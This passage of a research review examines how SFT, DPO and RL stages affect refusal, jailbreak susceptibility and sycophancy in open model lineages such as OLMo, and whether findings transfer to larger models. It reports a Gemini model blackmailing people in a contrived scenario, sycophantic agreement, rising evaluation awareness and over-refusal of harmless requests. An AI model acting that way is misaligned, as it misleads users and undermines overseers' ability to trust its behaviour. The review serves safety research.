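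The rise in Olmo 3 was 3.3 points on SycEval but 20 points in the tests by Blank and colleagues. The SFT checkpoint already gave in to SycEval's more elaborate rebuttals 60.5% of the time, which left less room for an increase. Blank and colleagues used short objections and questions that every model could answer, so their SFT checkpoint started from a much lower rate.

Yang and colleagues also scored the training data by how strongly it activates an internal direction for sycophancy. The four highest-scoring data sets in every family were SFT sets. They did not retrain any models, and they note that such scores do not prove a cause. The scores could also miss much of DPO's contribution, since the Olmo 3 pairs increase sycophancy without containing sycophantic text. Blank and colleagues studied only 7- and 8-billion-parameter models answering factual multiple-choice questions, so their results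 do not show where flattery or agreement with opinions comes from.

### Safety training followed by helpfulness training

Retraining also lets researchers vary the order of training stages. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) further trained four published assistants of 7 to 14 billion parameters with DPO, for safety, for helpfulness, or for one and then the other. Plaut used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a model acts through simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate, but the model can cause harm by acting carelessly, for instance by guessing a missing detail when it should ask. Judge models scored safety and helpfulness separately, each from 0 to 3.

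Write $S$ for a model trained only on safety, $H$ for one trained only on helpfulness, and $SH$ for one trained on safety and then helpfulness. The share of the safety gain that survives is

$$\text{persistence}=\frac{\text{safety}(SH)-\text{safety}(H)}{\text{safety}(S)-\text{safety}(H)}$$

If the safety scores were 2.5 for $S$, 1.5 for $H$ and 2.34 for $SH$, persistence would be 0.84, which is the average Plaut measured at both strengths of the DPO penalty. When helpfulness training came first, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain survived the safety training. Plaut ran every condition with three seeds, tested on tasks he had not used in training, and used different judges to label the training data and score the results.

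Latif et al. and Lu et al. found that models became less safe after DPO on general preference data. Plaut argues that his results don't contradict such work, because it measures refusal of harmful requests, while his agents mostly had to handle legitimate requests carefully. The preference data also differ. Safety and helpfulness scores were almost uncorrelated in his data ($R^2=0.01$), so choosing the more helpful response did not systematically favour the less safe one. By contrast, some of the OLMo 2 pairs directly reward compliance over refusal.

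This cannot be the whole explanation, because safety and helpfulness traded off strongly among the models he trained ($R^2=0.77$), and even training on both at once did not produce a model good at both. Plaut also hasn't ruled out that his helpfulness training was ineffective, in which case almost any earlier gain would appear to persist. Since the developers haven't disclosed their own post-training data, his experiment isolates the effect of the stages he added but doesn't explain why all four assistants scored poorly on safety at the start.

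### Three failed attempts to teach refusal with DPO

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, report that DPO failed to make their 1.7-billion-parameter model for Brazilian Portuguese refuse harmful requests. After SFT, the model refused only about 1% to 3% of them. Over two generations of the model, DPO failed with pairs from an existing corpus, with pairs that set a refusal against the model's own harmful answer, and with about 28,400 pairs from other developers.

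The training metrics were misleading in the attempt with the model's own answers. After 153 steps, the model favoured the refusal in nearly every training pair, yet it refused none of 16 new harmful requests. Menezes and colleagues explain that the metric compares two complete responses supplied by the trainer, whereas the model's behaviour depends on the tokens it picks itself, starting with the first.

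The reported numbers make this plausible. With $\beta=0.1$, a reward of +0.85 for the refusals means they gained 8.5 nats, or became about 4,900 times as probable. A refusal with an initial probability of one in a billion would still occur only once in about 200,000 samples. If the gain was spread over many tokens, the first few words may hardly have changed.

Plaut's DPO clearly made a model safer, so the Manacá result doesn't show that DPO is generally unable to do so. The tasks differed. DPO in OLMo 2 removed refusals in some contexts, but in Manacá it had to create them in a small model that had almost none, using a low learning rate. Plaut's models were also four to eight times as large.

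SFT succeeded where DPO had failed. After training on refusals mixed with helpful answers, the final model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests (95% interval 94.1 to 98.7) and wrongly refused 9.2% of 184 legitimate ones. The team also retrained the model six times, changing only the share of general-purpose examples. The wrong refusal rate fell from 32.4% at a 10% share to 5.9% at a 50% share, then rose to 11.8% at 60%. Each figure comes from one run and 34 requests, so the final rise is two more wrong refusals.

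### Costs and access

A single rerun is affordable. In *GAW-PO* (2026), which proposes a way to weight tokens in preference training, full DPO from the Olmo 3 7B Instruct SFT checkpoint on about 209,000 pairs took about 40 GPU-hours, or about $100 at the hourly price Xiao and Aranguri assume. Training on all 24 of their altered data sets would take nearly 1,000 GPU-hours at this rate, and probably more because OLMo 2's preference set is larger. Agents take more compute to train because their inputs are much longer. Plaut's experiments took roughly 400 GPU-days, and he trained small adapters because his hardware could not run full fine-tuning.

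Retraining is limited more by access to checkpoints, data and code than by cost. Xiao and Aranguri describe OLMo as the only recent, competitive model family that provides all three. Blank and colleagues could add only Tülu 3, which comes from the same institute as OLMo.

Xiao and Aranguri retrained for only one of the behaviours that their clusters revealed, because every altered data set requires a full DPO run. Ai2 reports a second case that offers some support, in which Goodfire later traced part of Olmo 3's increase in harmful compliance to pairs where the preferred response complied and the rejected one did not, and tested targeted changes to the data. Both cases use preference data from one institute, and Goodfire was involved in both. Xiao and Aranguri measured their models directly after DPO, but the released OLMo 2 Instruct model also went through RLVR, so their experiment does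 not show how much of the improvement would remain after that stage.

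## How well one checkpoint represents its training recipe

Most results so far come from lineages that a developer pretrained once. One run is enough to decide whether to use Olmo 3, because every user gets the same checkpoint. But anyone who claims that DPO weakens refusal, or that some data mix makes models safer, is assuming that the result would recur if the developer ran the recipe again. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption for refusal in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*.

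### 150 models from 75 pretraining runs

Chang and colleagues started from the one-billion-parameter DataDecide models, which cover 25 pretraining data mixes with three seeds each. The seed sets both the initial weights and the order of the 100 billion pretraining tokens. The team post-trained each of the 75 base models twice, changing only the order of the examples between runs. The post-training consisted of SFT on the Tülu 3 data, which include safety examples, and DPO on preference pairs from OLMo 2, with no reinforcement learning.

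They then gave all 150 models 3,212 prompts that wrap a harmful request in text meant to get past refusals, and collected 20 responses per prompt. The WildGuard classifier marked each response as a refusal or not. This gives each model a list of 3,212 non-refusal rates, one per prompt, and the correlation between two models' lists shows whether the same prompts succeed against both. The correlation can be high even if one model refuses far more often than the other.

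Rates based on 20 responses are noisy. A model that complies half the time might do so in 8 of 20 responses on one occasion and 12 on the next, so it would not correlate perfectly even with itself. To correct for this, Chang and colleagues split each model's responses into two halves and computed the correlation $h$ between the halves. From this they estimated the model's reliability $\rho$, the correlation to expect between two full sets of 20 responses, and divided the observed correlation $r_{ab}$ between models $a$ and $b$ by the geometric mean of their reliabilities:

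$$\rho=\frac{2h}{1+h},\qquad r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{ab}}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

Among twelve models trained on one of the mixes, pairs with the same base model had an observed correlation of 0.930, and reliabilities were around 0.945. Correcting for reliability gives a correlation of about $0.930/0.945\approx0.984$.

### Which prompts succeed

The table gives averages over the data mixes. A prompt counts as reliable against a model if the model complies at least nine times in ten.

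| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Reliable prompts that are also reliable against the other model | Most effective wrapper is the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (different order of post-training examples) | 0.984 | 75.0% | 67% |
| Data mix only (different pretraining run) | 0.811 | 60.9% | 27% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | Not reported |

Most of the drop comes with a new pretraining run, and also changing the data mix adds little. The gap between the first two rows was positive in all 25 mixes, ranging from 0.145 to 0.209. For one mix, Chang and colleagues also measured the gap in smaller models. It was 0.204 at 150 million parameters and 0.211 at 300 million, compared with 0.171 at one billion. Replacing the safety examples in SFT with others from public collections left the gap almost unchanged.

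The paper's title makes the disagreement sound larger than it is. A correlation of 0.811 is high, and the 10% of prompts that worked best against one model worked only about 7% less often against a model from another run of the same mix. Any two models would agree to some extent, because all of them tend to refuse the plainest requests and comply with those in the strongest wrappers. Many of the prompts combine the same wrappers with the same requests, so the team could estimate and subtract both effects. On those prompts, the gap between pairs of models that share a base model and pairs that don't then grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Models from different pretraining runs therefore differ most in how they respond to particular combinations of wrapper and request.

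The small effect of the data mix may also depend on which mixes DataDecide contains. These mixes come from five groups of source data, mostly filtered web text, and all the models learned to refuse from the same examples. A mix with a lot of text about safety might change the pattern more.

A model's list of rates is distinctive enough to identify its pretraining run. When two models from the same run had seen their post-training examples in different orders, the team could use one model's rates to find the other among all 75 runs every time, and 98% of the time with only 50 random prompts. This method might help trace the ancestry of a community model, but the team has demonstrated it only for models with the same post-training recipe.

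### How often prompts succeed

The data mix matters much more for a model's overall non-refusal rate. It accounts for 49% of the variance in this rate between models (95% interval 12 to 70%), while the pretraining run within a mix accounts for 32% and the order of post-training examples for 19%. The intervals are wide, but about half of the variation seems to come from chance differences in pretraining runs and example order.

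Comparing data mixes using one model from each therefore risks ranking them wrongly. In 23.4% of such comparisons, the single models ranked in the opposite order from the averages of all six models per mix. The true error rate is probably a little higher, because each single model is also included in the average it is judged against. Estimating a mix's average rate from a single model gave a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, nearly as large as the 3.5-point standard deviation of the averages across mixes. Using three base models with one post-training run each reduced the standard error to 1.99 points.

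Repeating only the post-training would help less. By a rough calculation from the variance shares, three post-training runs from one base model would lower the standard error to about 3.0 points, and more runs could not lower it below about 2.7. This limit matters less when a researcher retrains one checkpoint with two versions of the data, since both models inherit the same peculiarities. But changing the data might still have a larger or smaller effect with another base model.

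### The check against human labels

WildGuard often mislabeled refusals as non-refusals. In a sample of 383 responses from the 150 models, human annotators agreed with only 53% of its non-refusal labels, although it missed few actual non-refusals. Correcting for these errors lowers the average non-refusal rate from 52.8% to 27.8%.

Errors of this kind would not affect the correlations if they were evenly spread, because multiplying every rate by the same factor leaves a correlation unchanged. The greater danger is that two models with the same base often write nearly identical responses, so the classifier would make the same mistake on both and exaggerate their agreement. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model had written them or how WildGuard had judged them. Before correction for noise, the gap between models that share a base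 model and models that share only a data mix was 0.156 with the human labels (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294) and 0.203 with WildGuard's.

This confirms that the gap isn't just a classifier error, but the size of the gap remains uncertain. The four models also come from only two pretraining runs, so the human labels cover a single comparison between runs.

### Repeating a run with the same seed

Chang and colleagues also pretrained one of the base models twice more, with the original seed, code and data. Runs with the same seed can still differ, because GPUs can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. In a short test with three runs, nearly all groups of weights differed by a few parts per million after the first step. After 100 steps, the difference had grown to about 2%. By the end of a full rerun, the distance between its weights and the original's was 94%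 of the distance between the original's and those of a run with a different seed.

The models built on these same-seed runs had a corrected correlation of 0.844, slightly above the 0.814 for different seeds and far below the 0.985 for a shared base model. Sharing only the initial weights, or only the data order, had no detectable effect. The small advantage of a shared seed may not generalize, since Chang and colleagues repeated only one seed, and on harmless prompts the same-seed runs agreed slightly less than runs with different seeds. Even with the code, data and seed, an outsider therefore cannot recreate a particular base model and needs the published weights to study it.

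Post-training is much easier to repeat. When the team retrained twelve models from the same base models with the same seeds, each matched its earlier version almost perfectly (a corrected correlation of 0.9999). Changing only the seed of the DPO stage visibly changed refusal rates. Three models trained from one SFT checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, each with the DPO examples in a different order, refused 71.6%, 67.4% and 70.1% of SORRY-Bench requests.

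That spread of about four points is large enough to affect comparisons between training stages. The rise of 2 to 4 points in unsafe answers that Latif and colleagues found after DPO in Olmo 3 7B could partly reflect the order of its training examples. The comparison is loose because the models differ in size and OLMo 2 1B refuses much less often. Chance in the order of examples is less likely to explain the rise of about 11 points measured with SORRY-Bench's own judge in both branches.

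The same checks found an error in a published lineage. The team could not reproduce Ai2's SFT version of OLMo 2 1B from the base weights named in the model card. They compared weights and found that Ai2 had fine-tuned a different branch in the same repository. Anyone who assumed that the SFT model was trained from the named base model would have attributed some earlier differences to SFT.

### Refusal erosion and the last stretch of pretraining

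Two checkpoints can also behave alike and still respond differently to further training. Lu and colleagues measured this as *refusal erosion*, the fall in refusal during a stage after SFT. For a branch $c$, with $R$ as the share of harmful requests that a checkpoint refuses,

$$E(c)=R(\theta_c^{\text{SFT}})-R(\theta_c^{\text{after}})$$

This separates how much a model refuses at the start of a stage from how much of that refusal the stage removes.

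They took an OLMo 2 1B checkpoint after about 49 billion tokens of pretraining and split it into six branches. They trained each branch on 500 million more tokens from a different source, such as ordinary web text, mathematics, or harmful scenarios with critiques of unsafe replies. All six branches then went through the same SFT and DPO. After SFT, the web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety branch 88.2%. After DPO, these rates fell to 57.3% and 64.2%, the drops of 32.2 and 24.0 points given earlier. A developer who tested only the SFT checkpoints would have had no reason to prefer the safety branch, which refused more after DPO.

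Refusal phrases in the training text do not explain the protection. A branch trained on discussions of values and model behaviour had more explicit refusal language in its training text, but lost about as much refusal as the web branch. Nobody has explained why synthetic educational text gave partial protection on some benchmarks.

DPO also reduced refusal less when the safety text came last. Two further branches received the same safety text and the same filtered web text in opposite orders. Averaged over the three benchmarks, refusal fell by 20.9 points after DPO when the safety text came last and by 35.9 points when it came first.

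Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Lu and colleagues trained the web and safety branches with GRPO to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both learned the task about equally well (59.4% and 58.7% correct), but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch. With a second arithmetic task, it fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points, respectively. Neither task rewarded compliance with harmful requests, so training on unrelated problems can weaken refusal.

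The result also held in Pythia-1B, a model from another family, where DPO removed 25.3 points from the web branch and 10.5 from the safety branch.

The protection almost disappeared when the final stretch was tiny relative to the rest of pretraining. A final stretch of 500 million tokens gave 9.1 points of protection at the early checkpoint, where it was equal to about 1% of the earlier training. The protection fell to 3.0 points at a later checkpoint, where the share was 0.1%, and to 0.5 points at the 4-trillion-token checkpoint, where it was 0.0125%. The 3.0-point figure varied so much between seeds that the true effect could be zero. The amount of text alone does not explain the decline, because 50 million tokens still had a clear effect at the early checkpoint. Longer-trained models may also lose less of their refusal behavior. At the 4-trillion-token checkpoint, both branches still refused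 over 80% of harmful requests after DPO, so there was less loss for the safety text to prevent.

Olmo 3's mid-training mix equals about 1.7% of its pretraining tokens, which is in the range where Lu and colleagues found an effect. But their final stretch of training was entirely safety text. If safety text made up 1% of a mid-training mix the size of Olmo 3's, it would equal about 0.017% of pretraining tokens, close to the point where the effect disappeared.

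The safety branch kept a general readiness to refuse. It also refused harmless requests more often than the web branch did, and the two branches' responses differed at most weakly in harmfulness when scored with a separate classifier.

### Reconciling the two studies

Chang and colleagues found that the data mix strongly affects how often prompts succeed overall but has little influence on which ones succeed. Lu and colleagues measured something different and found that a small amount of data late in training changes how much refusal survives. Chang and colleagues could not have seen this effect, because none of their mixes ended with a stretch of safety text.

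The work by Chang and colleagues exposes a gap in the earlier study. Lu and colleagues used three seeds for SFT and DPO, but those seeds do not show how much the results would vary if they repeated the extra pretraining. In principle, one lucky run of the extra pretraining could have made the safety branch more resistant. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the safety branch also lost less of its refusal behavior in Pythia and when the team rebuilt it using each safety document only once.

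Other groups have reported related effects in other lineages. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), GRPO with only general prompts reduced safety by 13.2 points in the ordinary Qwen3-4B and by 1.4 points in a version that had earlier been mid-trained on safety. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) found that SafeLM-1.7B, which had safety data throughout pretraining, largely kept its safety after fine-tuning but was less useful than a model made safe in post-training. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) found that later SFT on harmless data could erase a desired behaviour from Qwen3-32B without reducing its capabilities. The behaviour survived better if the model had first been mid-trained on documents about that behaviour.

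These studies use different models and methods, which makes it more plausible that early exposure helps safety survive later training. They do not test whether safety text must come last. The SafeLM result suggests that safety text can help when spread throughout pretraining, although that model was trained on far more of it. Plaut found that safety gains could survive later helpfulness training without any change to pretraining, so early exposure is evidently only one of several influences on whether safety lasts.

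### How many prompts, runs and lineages

A larger test set makes the measurement of one checkpoint more precise, but says nothing about how a second run would have turned out. If a researcher trains $R$ models with one recipe and collects $N$ responses from each, the standard error of the average rate is roughly

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{resp}}^2}{R\,N}}$$

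where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the spread between runs and $\sigma_{\text{resp}}$ the spread between single responses. Chang and colleagues collected about 64,000 responses per model. For a fixed set of prompts, the sampling error on a rate near 50% is then at most 0.2 points, while the error from having only one run was 3.44 points. Doubling the number of prompts would hardly have changed the total.

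Results from other training projects suggest that this is not limited to refusal. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes a Turkish model with 151 million parameters. Training the released recipe with three seeds gave 3, 9 and 18 failures in 50 trials of whether the model describes itself correctly. Larger models can vary too. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model on Greek reasoning data scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That spread was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that the study tested. With only three runs, the standard deviation is very uncertain (a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points), so three seeds can reveal a problem but not measure it well.

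Researchers sometimes sample a model repeatedly instead of retraining it because sampling takes less compute. *SHARD* (2026), which tests a method for making models both safe and helpful, drew five sets of responses from each of two trained models and acknowledges that this does not replace retraining with several seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, accepts a single seed for quantities such as processing speed, where repeated measurements within one run limit the error, but not for a two-point gain in accuracy or a claim that a method is stable.

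Even repeated runs of one recipe do not support a general claim about a method. If DPO weakens refusal in every run of Olmo 3, the cause may be Olmo's preference data, and only other lineages can show whether the effect is more general. If a method had no consistent effect and each lineage were equally likely to move in either direction, five independent lineages would all move the same way one time in 16. Two would do so half the time, so agreement between two is weak evidence. Agreement is even weaker evidence when the lineages share a base model or training data.

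Few researchers meet this standard because it takes so much compute. Chang and colleagues needed about 745 GPU-hours to pretrain one 1-billion-parameter model and about 30 to post-train it. They cite an earlier project in which each 7-billion-parameter run took about 15,000 GPU-hours on older hardware. A workable compromise is to measure the variation between runs in small models, then check whether the effect has the same direction in several larger published lineages.

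### The case for transfer to the strongest models

The strongest models of late 2026 are much larger than those in these experiments. Their developers use far more reinforcement learning and don't publish the intermediate stages, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparisons on them.

The best evidence for transfer comes from Google DeepMind, which has access to its own checkpoints. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, the company's interpretability team applied Gemini's SFT data to a checkpoint that had only been pretrained. The team reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and SFT together, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. This surprised the team, but it fits the Olmo 3 results, in which SFT produced most of the fall in unsafe answers and much of the social sycophancy.

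Google DeepMind does not extend the claim to other model families and notes that it may not hold for future versions of Gemini. Commenters on *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* asked which kinds of training the team counts as SFT. They also suggested that the result might only mean that Google's reinforcement learning for safety is ineffective, in which case reinforcement learning might matter much more for a developer with better methods.

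Some findings also hold across open models of different sizes. De la Fuente and Conmy found that fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on another model's reasoning lowered its score on difficult science questions more than fine-tuning it on its own reasoning did. They saw a similar loss in Qwen3-32B and recovered most of it by mixing in the model's own answers to unrelated prompts. These experiments cover only SFT and models of up to 32 billion parameters.

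*Position* (2025), which calls for requiring leading developers to release small "analog" versions of their models, cites further evidence, including similar internal features across model sizes and interventions that work on more than one model. This evidence supports developing interpretability tools on small models, but it is less relevant to whether a training stage has the same effect on small and large models.

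### The case against

Small models can be a poor guide to large ones even for ordinary performance. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) quotes earlier work on a "scaling gap", in which findings from small experiments often fail to hold in large ones, and attributes part of the problem to small models being unusually hard to tune. It proposes careful tuning at small scale and simple rules for applying the results to larger models, but only for research that changes the model and keeps the data fixed. This excludes most of the questions about refusal and sycophancy, which concern the data.

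The results may also depend on the amount of reinforcement learning. Chang and colleagues used none, and Lu and colleagues trained on 4,000 arithmetic problems. In the longest published run, that of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, the safety score was still rising at the last step, and verbalized evaluation awareness had also increased. A finding that SFT matters most in models with little or no reinforcement learning might therefore not hold for models with much more of it.

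The same kind of training stage can also produce different traits in different models. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* examines three traits that Gemini has after SFT alone and that other models lack: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived scenario. It also reports that filtering examples of unwanted behaviour out of the SFT data often works surprisingly poorly. By contrast, removing selected preference pairs from OLMo 2's training data reduced the harmful compliance that Xiao and Aranguri had traced. The difference may be due to the stage, the behaviour or the model, so a method that works on one model lineage needs to be tested again on another.

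The direction of a training stage's effect is more likely to transfer than its size, and a list of prompts that succeed against a small model is least likely to transfer. Analog models would have the same limitation, because each comes from a separate pretraining run, and even models of the same size trained on the same data differ in which prompts succeed against them. Outsiders could use an analog to study what each stage of a developer's recipe does only if the developer also released the intermediate checkpoints. They would still have to test the large model itself to find its particular weaknesses.
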